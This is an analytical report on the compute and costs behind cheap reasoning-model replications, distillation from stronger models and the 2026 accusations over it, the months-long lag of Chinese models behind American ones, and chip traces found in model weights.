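R1 was itself cheap to train, but it was built on an expensive model. Guo and colleagues put its training at 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. The experimental R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, R1 took 41,000, and generating examples for fine-tuning took 5,000.

R1's additional training cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It used only about 5% of the chip-hours for the two combined. The $294,000 also excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments, such as those with a model of about 30 billion parameters on older A100 chips. Epoch AI considers many of the claims about how cheaply DeepSeek trained R1 overstated.

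The replications omit the same kind of cost. Qwen2.5-32B has 32.5 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about

6 × 32.5 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Alibaba's chips had worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's and cost the same to rent, pretraining Qwen2.5-32B would have cost about $5.7 million. The next table lists estimated costs for the smaller Qwen models at the same prices, assuming they were trained on the same amount of text.

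| Project | Cost of the added training | Estimated cost of pretraining the base model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | $14 | $5.7 million | 400,000 |
| TinyZero | $30 | $0.5 million | 18,000 |
| DeepScaleR | $4,500 | $0.3 million | 60 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | $7,800 | $0.3 million | 35 |
| R1 | $294,000 | $5.6 million | 19 |

These are rough minimums for the base models. They exclude Alibaba's experiments, the work of collecting and writing training text, and the extra mathematical training given to the models that DeepScaleR and VibeThinker used. The table also omits the stronger models that wrote the solutions for s1 and for DeepScaleR's starting point.

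A team that can download a base model doesn't have to pay to train it, so it has no reason to count that cost. The low figures are a fair measure of the compute needed to add reasoning to an open-weight model. But they are little help in estimating what a developer would need without one, or in predicting what would happen if companies like Alibaba stopped releasing theirs.

R1 inherited more from its base model than pretraining compute. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B, which had about as much pretraining compute as R1-Zero's base model. The two runs had a similar number of steps, with 512 answers per step, but R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME 2024 and the Qwen model scored 47.0%. Longer answers late in training helped R1-Zero, but it also started higher, at 15.6%, whereas Zeng and colleagues measured 4.5% for the Qwen base model. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts architecture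 and training data probably produced a better base model with the same amount of compute.

### How much did the models learn?

Guo and colleagues credit some of R1-Zero's success to the large amount of mathematics and computer code in V3's pretraining text, which enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions. Reinforcement learning could then select the good ones. The Qwen models may have gained even more from pretraining. Zeng and colleagues used a language model to look for habits such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters already showed these habits before reinforcement learning, and training changed them little. The researchers attribute this to synthetic text in Qwen's pretraining data.

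In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding its answers at random. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when only correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so about three quarters of the improvement did not depend on knowing which answers were right.

Their explanation is that training strengthened a useful habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math often writes code as part of its reasoning, and it is more accurate when it does, even though it can't run the code. Under random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose from about 65% to more than 90%. The training method limits how far each update can change the model, and this limit favors behavior that is already common. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked the habit, gained little or nothing from random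 rewards.

This is a good reason to distrust small gains on MATH-500 when a team has tested only Qwen models. It can't account for all the replication results, because Zeng and colleagues' recipe also improved models from other families. Llama 3.1 8B went from 39.7% to 79.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and Mistral Small 24B went from 43.6% to 70.6% on MATH-500. Some of this improvement may come from learning to finish an answer properly, since untrained base models often ramble until they reach the length limit. But Mistral Small also learned to check its work and try a different approach, behaviors that were almost absent at first and appeared in about half its answers by the end of training.

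The trained Mistral Small also solved more problems than its base model even when both had up to 128 attempts at each, with a lead of 13 to 30 percentage points. This suggests that training did more than improve its odds on problems it could already solve. Studies that found the opposite often used Qwen base models, which had less to learn about how to reason. A base model that rarely checks its work may have more to gain from training.

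Contamination is a separate worry, because the pretraining text may have included test questions or discussions of them, and a model's correct answers could then come partly from memorization. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a sequence of ten words or word pieces with a test question, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this misses paraphrases and that older benchmarks may be contaminated.

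AIME 2025 is a check on memorization, because it took place after V3 and Qwen2.5 were released. R1 scored about 75% on it, compared with 79.8% on AIME 2024, so memorization can't account for much of its result. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32-billion-parameter model fell further, from 48.1% to 36.0%. Each year's competition has only 30 problems, so this drop amounts to fewer than four problems and might just reflect a harder set. Even 36% is far above the base model's score on AIME 2024.

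The gains also extend somewhat beyond competition problems. After reinforcement learning, Open-Reasoner-Zero's largest model scored 74.4% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of many academic subjects, compared with 55.1% for the base model and 69.2% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. But MMLU-Pro questions still have short, checkable answers, and most of the small projects reported even less about other abilities.

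### What was cheap to copy

R1's mathematical reasoning was the easiest part to copy, and it came almost entirely from reinforcement learning on the base model. R1-Zero scored nearly as well as R1 on AIME, but it mixed English and Chinese in the same answer and did badly on many ordinary tasks.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
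| Aider (editing computer code) | 12.2% | 53.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers to general requests) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

DeepSeek used only about 46,000 more chip-hours, or $92,000, to turn R1-Zero's method into R1. But it also needed about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 examples of other tasks, including writing and answering factual questions. It trained separate models to judge whether answers were helpful and safe, and human annotators checked some of the examples. This stage depended more on data and labor than on chips, and the low-budget projects mostly skipped it.

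None of the low-budget replications reproduced the base model. A small team with an open-weight model can now get much of R1's ability in mathematics for a few thousand dollars, especially if it can also train on a stronger model's solutions. A developer starting from nothing would first need millions of dollars' worth of chip time to train a base model.

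## How much compute does training on a stronger model's outputs save?

Training on a stronger model's outputs, or distillation, probably cuts the compute a developer needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, and by much more on some narrow tests. It favors followers because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. During 2026, American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of using it on a huge scale without permission. By November, the American companies' safeguards had reportedly begun to delay new Chinese models.

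### Why it favors the follower

In distillation, a strong model (the teacher) answers a large set of questions, the developer throws out the bad answers, and a second model (the student) learns to predict the rest token by token. Epoch AI notes that the term originally meant training the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Commercial customers mostly receive only text, so a follower usually has to train on text alone.

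With distillation, a weak model doesn't have to find successful solutions itself, which can take a great many attempts in reinforcement learning. The teacher's solution also shows what to write at every step, whereas reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward gives one score for the whole attempt.

A developer training on a stronger model's outputs can use the same answer many times. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* cites a former Alibaba engineer who said that reusing the answers to expensive queries is the attraction for Chinese developers short of compute. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

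The leading developer pays for research and training once, then sells its model's outputs. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Fable model. DeepSeek distilled R1 using about 800,000 examples that averaged roughly 5,000 tokens each, for a total that Epoch AI calculates as 4 billion tokens. Generating that much text with Fable would cost $200,000.

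### Smaller students learn less

DeepSeek's students were Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. The scores in the table come from Epoch AI, and the compute estimates assume that Alibaba pretrained every size on 18 trillion tokens.

| Model | Pretraining compute relative to R1's | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (37 billion active parameters) | 1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
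| Student with 32 billion parameters | About the same | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 14 billion | About half | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | About a quarter | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | About a twentieth | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The student with 14 billion parameters scores only about three points lower than the one with 32 billion on both AIME and GPQA Diamond. Scores drop quickly below 14 billion. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, is only about nine points better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models of these sizes scored under 5% on AIME before any reasoning training, so distillation added about 68 points at 32 billion parameters and at most 29 at 1.5 billion. The drop might have been steeper if the two smallest students had not started from versions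 of Qwen2.5 with extra mathematical training.

Distillation therefore behaves somewhat like a scale-dependent gain, because a developer with a bigger, better-pretrained student gets more from the same teacher. But distillation is still the better option for a very small developer, because reinforcement learning alone achieves little on AIME at 1.5 billion parameters.

The same results give a rough estimate of the compute saved. The 7-billion-parameter student used less than a quarter of the pretraining compute of the Qwen2.5-32B copy that DeepSeek trained only by reinforcement learning, yet it scored higher on AIME. Matching that copy's 55.0% on GPQA Diamond would take a student with between 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, which would reduce pretraining compute by a factor of two to five. This comparison rests on a single reinforcement-learning run and again excludes the compute used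 to train R1.

### Savings on broad abilities

Epoch AI's own comparison gives a similar result for GPQA Diamond, where distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute, but on MATH they needed orders of magnitude less. Some of the MATH saving probably comes from reasoning at length, which ordinary Qwen2.5 models don't do. Epoch AI distrusts both figures because they differ so much, and looked for cases in which a model kept about 95% of the original performance across many subjects.

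Epoch AI found two imperfect examples. The first is Olmo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Training a model of the same size on a sixth of the tokens is usually estimated to take a sixth of the compute. But distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the compute savings from distillation.

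OpenAI's "mini" models are the other case. OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes, but judging by their speed, they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. However, the mini models do much worse on some tests.

Epoch AI concedes that one example measures tokens and the other parameters, and that it isn't clear how to convert either into compute, so its estimate of a severalfold saving is a weak guess. If the saving were fourfold, the leader would still have 2.5 times as much effective compute as a follower with a tenth of its actual compute.

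That leaves open whether the follower needs many chips to distill in the first place. Anthropic argues that it does, and that distillation therefore strengthens the case for export controls. The arithmetic gives this argument only partial support. One pass over 4 billion tokens with a 32.5-billion-parameter student takes

6 × 32.5 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is less than 1/4,000 of the student's pretraining compute. At the speed of the chips that trained DeepSeek-V3, it would take about 560 chip-hours, which would cost about $1,100 at $2 per chip-hour. Training a model of V3's size on even 100 billion tokens would take V3's cluster only about eight hours. The follower needs its chips mainly to pretrain the student and to continue with reinforcement learning afterwards.

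### What the student doesn't learn

A student model learns best what the developer asked the teacher about. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on chosen benchmarks but worse in general, citing, for example, the mini models' poor recall of facts. It also doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher would keep the same broad abilities.

Further reinforcement learning can help a small student model outperform much larger models on a narrow test, as it did for VibeThinker-1.5B on AIME. Outperforming the teacher across all subjects is much harder, and the follower can't start until the teacher is available. The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers cautioned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

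Epoch AI thinks one of Meta's training methods would also be much harder to use with only outside access to somebody else's model. Meta trained some Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one that was still being trained, so that the smaller models could be trained on as much data as the larger one.

### The 2026 accusations

Leading companies routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models, and the practice isn't illegal in itself. The dispute is over distilling another company's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

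In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distill American models, according to Defense One (2026). The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said the companies had concentrated on Claude's most distinctive abilities, such as programming, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks. It also said that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

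Anthropic also accused Alibaba in June and published larger totals in September. The September figures below come from Exame and from The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12 million (two weeks in July) |
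| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total reported |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million (May to July) |

These counts are only a rough guide to how much training data the companies obtained. Epoch AI assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure the researcher Nathan Lambert suggested. At that rate, MiniMax would have collected at least 100 billion tokens by February, which Lambert thinks could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. DeepSeek would have collected about 1.5 billion, less than half of what it used to distill R1. If the February count was complete, Claude's answers can't have been a large part of DeepSeek's training data at that point, though DeepSeek may have used other models' outputs.

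In an April memorandum, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. According to Asia Times, he also wrote that the resulting models don't match the full performance of the originals. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports his view that they can still seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Epoch AI interprets the benchmark evidence similarly. Kratsios named no company, but in September the FBI and two other American security agencies named six, including all four in the table.

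Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February. In July, Moonshot denied that distillation explained the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credited changes to the architecture. China's embassy in Washington told the Associated Press that it opposed "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies, according to a report carried by Newsday. When American officials raised distillation in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

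Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, but outsiders can't check its records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Even accurate counts wouldn't show how much distillation improved the Chinese models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions, acknowledges that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any one company's development. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies said it was one factor among several, along with engineering, data and model design.

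### Withdrawing access

A leader can stop selling answers to a follower, or reserve its best models for selected customers. But distillation is hard to tell from ordinary use. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared the task to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". In February, Anthropic said it had built systems to detect distillation and tightened its checks on some kinds of account. It was also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. The American companies share some information about suspected distillation, but Just Security reports that uncertainty about competition law limits how much.

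The government's measures have mostly been preparatory. In his memorandum, Kratsios promised that the government would share information with American companies, develop best practices with them and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill that would require the government to list the companies responsible and authorize sanctions against them. In June, Osmonbekov (2026) noted that export controls didn't cover large-scale unauthorized distillation. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation that amounts to theft.

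The companies' own safeguards seem to have had more effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a late-November Reuters report in The Business Times, cites an unnamed person who said the safeguards had helped delay GLM-5.5, Zhipu AI's next flagship model. Another said they had slowed Moonshot, which had begun to distill models from Google and Meta instead. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* also reports that many Chinese companies were turning to Google. A developer can apparently switch to distilling another company's model, so two companies' safeguards have a limited effect while a third sells answers of similar quality.

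If distillation were the main reason for Chinese progress, effective safeguards should slow that progress noticeably. Their effect has been harder to isolate since 19 November, when the United States began restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. Chan told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that he expects losing access to American models' answers to affect post-training first, and so the smaller updates between flagship releases, while a chip shortage would mainly hold back the large pretraining runs behind the flagships.

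## How far behind are chip-restricted developers now, and why?

Most evaluations in 2026 put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American ones. Chinese developers have perhaps an eighth of the compute, but the compute needed to match any given model falls so fast that they could be only seven or eight months behind even if they were no more efficient than American developers. Distillation, benchmarks that overstate the Chinese models' abilities, and better chips than outsiders assumed may explain the shorter estimates.

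### Estimates of the lag

Evaluators measure a developer's lag by testing its new model and finding how much earlier a leading developer first released one that did as well. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag by about four months in 2026. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this is also a rough measure of the lag for chip-restricted developers.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that, on cybersecurity tasks, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, its estimate of the gap was six to ten months. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presents this cybersecurity result as a general finding.

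When DeepSeek released V4 in April, its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), said that V4-Pro fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning tests, which suggested a lag of three to six months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4-Pro on cybersecurity, software, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning, and found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months older. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that V4-Pro nearly matched the best American models only in mathematics. CAISI also concluded that the gap was widening, while the Artificial Analysis index showed it holding fairly steady. The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda, but developers can't easily prepare a model for private tests like those CAISI used.

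A test based on the board game Risk gave a longer lag. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026), models played the game against each other under time limits. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 did somewhat worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was 10 to 13 months older. However, GPT-5.1 beat newer OpenAI models, so results evidently depend on speed as well as general ability.

In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months. This is a press estimate, not a test result. The article also cites Mozilla's estimate of three to six months and Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, which is longer than Epoch AI's figure for open-weight models in general.

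| Who made the estimate | Date | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, for V4-Pro | April 2026 | Its own reasoning tests | 3–6 months |
| Epoch AI, for open-weight models | 2026 | Combined benchmark scores | About 4 months |
| AISI, for open-weight models | July 2026 | Cybersecurity tasks | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, for V4-Pro | By mid-May 2026 | Tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| Ahmed, for Chinese models | November 2026 | Press estimate | Up to 9 months |
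| Risk experiment, for Kimi K2.6 | May 2026 | Timed games | At least 10–13 months |

Some analysts measure the gap by comparing scores instead of dates. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence found that the American lead on LiveBench, a collection of tests, shrank from 15% early in 2026 to 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. But gaps in scores shrink as models approach a test's maximum, and DeepSeek's model still lost 14% more points than Anthropic's.

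### The compute gap

One of the more detailed estimates comes from Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View, who visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics laboratories. In an essay published in Chinese as Huxiu's *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), they estimate that the United States had three times as much usable AI compute as China in 2023 and nearly eight times as much by early 2026. They also estimate that Chinese laboratories, including their capacity in Malaysia and Singapore, had about as much compute at the end of 2025 as American laboratories had two years earlier.

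Much of this compute serves customers. Azhar and Petrovic calculate that if half did, the amount left for training was about what American laboratories had in mid-2023. Domestic chips can't quickly make up the difference. Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, each roughly as good as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. By October 2025, Nvidia had already shipped an estimated seven million chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the newer Blackwell generation.

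An eightfold gap is close to the fivefold to sevenfold gap implied by Rhodium Group's figures for AI construction in September 2026. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap has stayed about the same. It found that the gap in training compute between notable American and Chinese models had grown moderately, but some of the largest models used their compute inefficiently.

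A national ratio can also understate the gap between individual developers, because five companies dominate American training compute while China's smaller supply is spread across many more.

### Why the lag can stay constant

A lag in months depends on how fast the leader is moving as well as on how much more compute it has. In a simple model,

lag in years = ln(G / e) / ln(g × p)

G is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and g is the factor by which the leader's training compute grows each year. The compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of p each year, and e is any further advantage that only the follower has. The leader's models from a year ago took g times less compute than its current ones, and newer methods can match those older models with p times less compute than they originally took. Faster progress therefore means that each month of lag represents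 a larger difference in compute.

Azhar and Petrovic's figures imply that American compute grew about eightfold in two years, or 2.8x a year. In 2023, when the compute gap was threefold, the lag would have been about 6.2 months if p was at its historical rate of 3x a year and e was 1. With today's eightfold gap and Epoch AI's current estimate of 10x a year for p, the lag would be 7.5 months. On these estimates, the lag has grown by little more than a month while the compute gap has nearly tripled.

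The 10x rate already includes some of the benefit of training on stronger models' outputs, and the two rates are based on different measures of performance, so the example doesn't prove that this is why the lag stayed constant. But if progress is as fast as Epoch AI estimates, the lag could stay roughly constant even as the chip shortage grows.

The lag also rises and falls as companies release models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because American companies had released better models. Public comparisons may also leave out models that a leading developer has finished but not released.

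### DeepSeek V4, V4.1 and Kimi K3

The newest Chinese models show what developers can do at this level of compute. All four in the table are open-weight mixture-of-experts models that can handle up to a million tokens at once. The compute estimates for DeepSeek's models use the same rule as the estimate for V3.

| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release in 2026 | April | April | September | July |
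| Total parameters | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in a lookup memory | 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 13 billion | 49 billion | 8 billion when reading, 16 billion when writing | 104 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 32 trillion | 33 trillion | 45 trillion | Not given at launch |
| Estimated pretraining compute (FLOP) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | Roughly 10²⁵ |

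The estimate for K3 is the least certain. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue's analysis of published weights, estimates that K3 needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 for V4-Pro. That would mean K3 took about as much compute as V4-Pro or slightly more, but the full range for K3 is 1,000 to 8,000 chips.

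V4-Pro's pretraining took about three times as much compute as V3's. DeepSeek didn't publish a cost this time, and Hindustan Times' *Why DeepSeek's new model has been met with a shrug* infers that V4 was not cheap to build. At V3's chip speed and rental price, V4-Pro's pretraining would have cost about $16 million, which is still modest but excludes experiments, failed runs and post-training.

Many of V4's improvements reduce the compute and memory needed to process long texts. Some of its attention layers merge the stored information about neighboring tokens and then use only the most relevant merged entries. Others merge far more tokens at a time and use all the merged entries. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro uses 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for keys and values.

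V4.1-Flash goes further. Most of the prompt can pass through only the lower 20 of the model's 40 layers, because the upper 20 take their long-range information from the lower half's output. This nearly halves the computation needed to read the prompt. The layers also share stored information, kept as 4-bit numbers. The main store uses 890 bytes per token, about an eightieth of V3's, not counting a small store for the most recent tokens.

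These changes mostly reduce the cost of using a model. They should also help with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes millions of long attempts, but they don't explain how a developer could pretrain a strong model with little compute.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the newer model's technical report, has better evidence on that. Before post-training, V4.1-Flash roughly matched V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and programming, and did 5% to 10% better on tests that DeepSeek had held back. DeepSeek attributes these results partly to better data. During training, the model has to predict every token, so both halves of the network run and all 16 billion active parameters count toward compute. On that basis, V4.1-Flash took about 2.2 times less pretraining compute than V4-Pro, which came out five months earlier. That is equivalent to a reduction of about 7x a year, although this estimate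 rests on one pair of models and DeepSeek's own tests.

Moonshot's claim for K3 is more modest. In its launch post, Kimi (2026), the company says changes to the architecture, training and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, its model from a year earlier. This single figure doesn't show whether the advantage grows with scale.

K3's router picks 16 of 896 experts (1.8%) for each token, compared with 8 of 256 (3.1%) in V3. K3 also replaces ordinary attention in three quarters of its attention layers with a fixed-size memory, similar to an LSTM's. The remaining attention layers can still attend to the whole text. Each layer can also use the output of much earlier layers, not just the one before it.

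Moonshot chose to use more than twice as many active parameters as V4-Pro, while DeepSeek cut the number in V4.1-Flash. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot reasoned that developers of open-weight models had invested heavily in reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but most of their base models had stayed at around a trillion parameters. Moonshot therefore expected the gap to the best closed models to widen unless pretraining grew too. This suggests that at least one leading Chinese laboratory doubts that efficiency can substitute for scale.

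### What explains so small a gap?

The next table uses the simple model of the lag to estimate roughly how large an extra advantage a follower with one-eighth of the leader's compute would need to achieve each lag. A value of 1x means no extra advantage.

| Lag | If the compute needed falls 3x a year | If it falls 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.9x | 2.6x |
| 6 months | 2.7x | 1.5x |
| 8 months | 1.9x | 0.9x |

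Real efficiency gains explain how Chinese developers keep improving, but not necessarily why they stay so close to American ones. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish much of what they do, so American companies can copy it. V3's compressed attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, spread to several Chinese competitors within about a year. The American companies publish much less, so nobody outside them can say whether Chinese methods are better.

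Distillation is more likely to be an advantage that leaders don't share. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it reduces compute needs severalfold, which would cover every value in the table. But adding the full saving to the 10x rate would count part of it twice.

Benchmark selection probably accounts for part of the difference between the estimates. DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates for the same model differ by up to five months, and CAISI found the smallest gap in mathematics, where a program can check answers and followers can train models with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek claims that V4.1-Flash matches the best closed models on most benchmarks but admits to a gap on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. Moonshot likewise acknowledges a "noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the best American models.

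Testing conditions can also affect scores. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* gives Moonshot's results on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, as 42% for K3 and 35% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot notes that Fable 5 triggered its fallback behavior on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score. Fable 5 led K3 by 59.9 to 57.1 on the independent Artificial Analysis index, which is close enough that selective testing can't explain all of K3's performance.

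### Traces of Blackwell chips

The developers may also have had better chips than outsiders thought. The United States requires a license to export Blackwell chips to China. In November 2026, DePue reported that six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group carried traces of these chips.

Before training, a developer sets the model's parameters to random numbers. The software generates them from a starting number, called a seed, and their arrangement depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. The B200 and B300 have 148 cores, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Training changes the parameters but leaves faint traces of their initial values. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for initial values that fit those traces.

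With so many combinations, some will match by chance. DePue expected the best chance match to reach about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method's results also matched developers' own statements in all 24 cases where they had named their hardware. DePue confirmed the results for V4-Flash and K3 on physical Blackwell chips.

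The analysis shows how a developer created a model's initial weights. It doesn't prove that the same chips trained the model, because a developer could in principle create the weights on one machine and train them on another. It also doesn't show where the chips were, how the company got access to them or whether anyone broke export rules. AMD chips with an unusual configuration could leave the same traces, but DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the others.

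If DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on Blackwell chips, it needed about as many as the 2,048 older chips it used for V3, even though V4-Pro took roughly three times the compute. DeepSeek would then be less constrained than its public statements about V3 suggested. But the estimate of V4-Pro's training compute, 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, wouldn't change, because it depends only on the model and its training data. Better chips can explain how DeepSeek had enough compute for that training run and for experiments and reinforcement learning, but not why the resulting model was so good.

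A small lag doesn't require Blackwell chips either. The newest models DePue could analyze from Alibaba, Zhipu AI, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all showed traces of older Hopper chips. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 was one of the models AISI put four to seven months behind.

### Did DeepSeek train V4 on Nvidia or Huawei chips?

Accounts of V4's hardware conflict. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* notes that many outlets report that DeepSeek trains on Huawei's Ascend chips, but that DeepSeek hasn't disclosed this in its model documentation. According to TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a senior American official told Reuters in February that DeepSeek had used Blackwell chips.

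ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* offers a way to reconcile these accounts. It cites a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that V4 was released late partly because DeepSeek was moving its training software from Nvidia to Huawei chips, and that a training run failed in mid-2025. ChinaTalk concludes that DeepSeek still trained V4 on Nvidia chips. Hindustan Times also reports that DeepSeek tried Huawei's chips and eventually went back to Nvidia's.

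The evidence suggests that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for the main training run. The traces in the weights are independent of the official's claim and point to the same generation of chips. It would also be odd to create the initial weights on scarce Blackwell chips and then train on Ascend, though DeepSeek could have used Huawei chips for some later stage. Huawei's clearest role is in running the finished model. On 24 April, Huawei confirmed that its Ascend systems would support V4, and DeepSeek had written much of the model's low-level software to be easier to move between different makers' chips.

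### Can efficiency make up for a tenfold gap?

Epoch AI concludes that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete at the frontier through efficiency alone. It sees no reason for such a developer to invent better methods faster. Google and OpenAI, both rich in compute, developed the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. The leaders can also pay researchers more. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 for junior researchers at DeepSeek. Leaders and followers can copy each other, so distillation is the followers' main advantage. Epoch AI says that its evidence is limited and that another breakthrough as large as reasoning could change its conclusion.

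Azhar and Petrovic make the most direct case against this view. They argue that with two-year-old levels of compute, Chinese models should be at least two years behind. They conclude from a lag of six to eight months that Chinese laboratories get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict. But the two-year prediction assumes that training methods haven't improved. In the simple model above, an eightfold gap produces a two-year lag if p is 1 and a lag of 7.5 months if p is 10. Most of the supposed Chinese advantage in efficiency could therefore be progress that American developers have made too.

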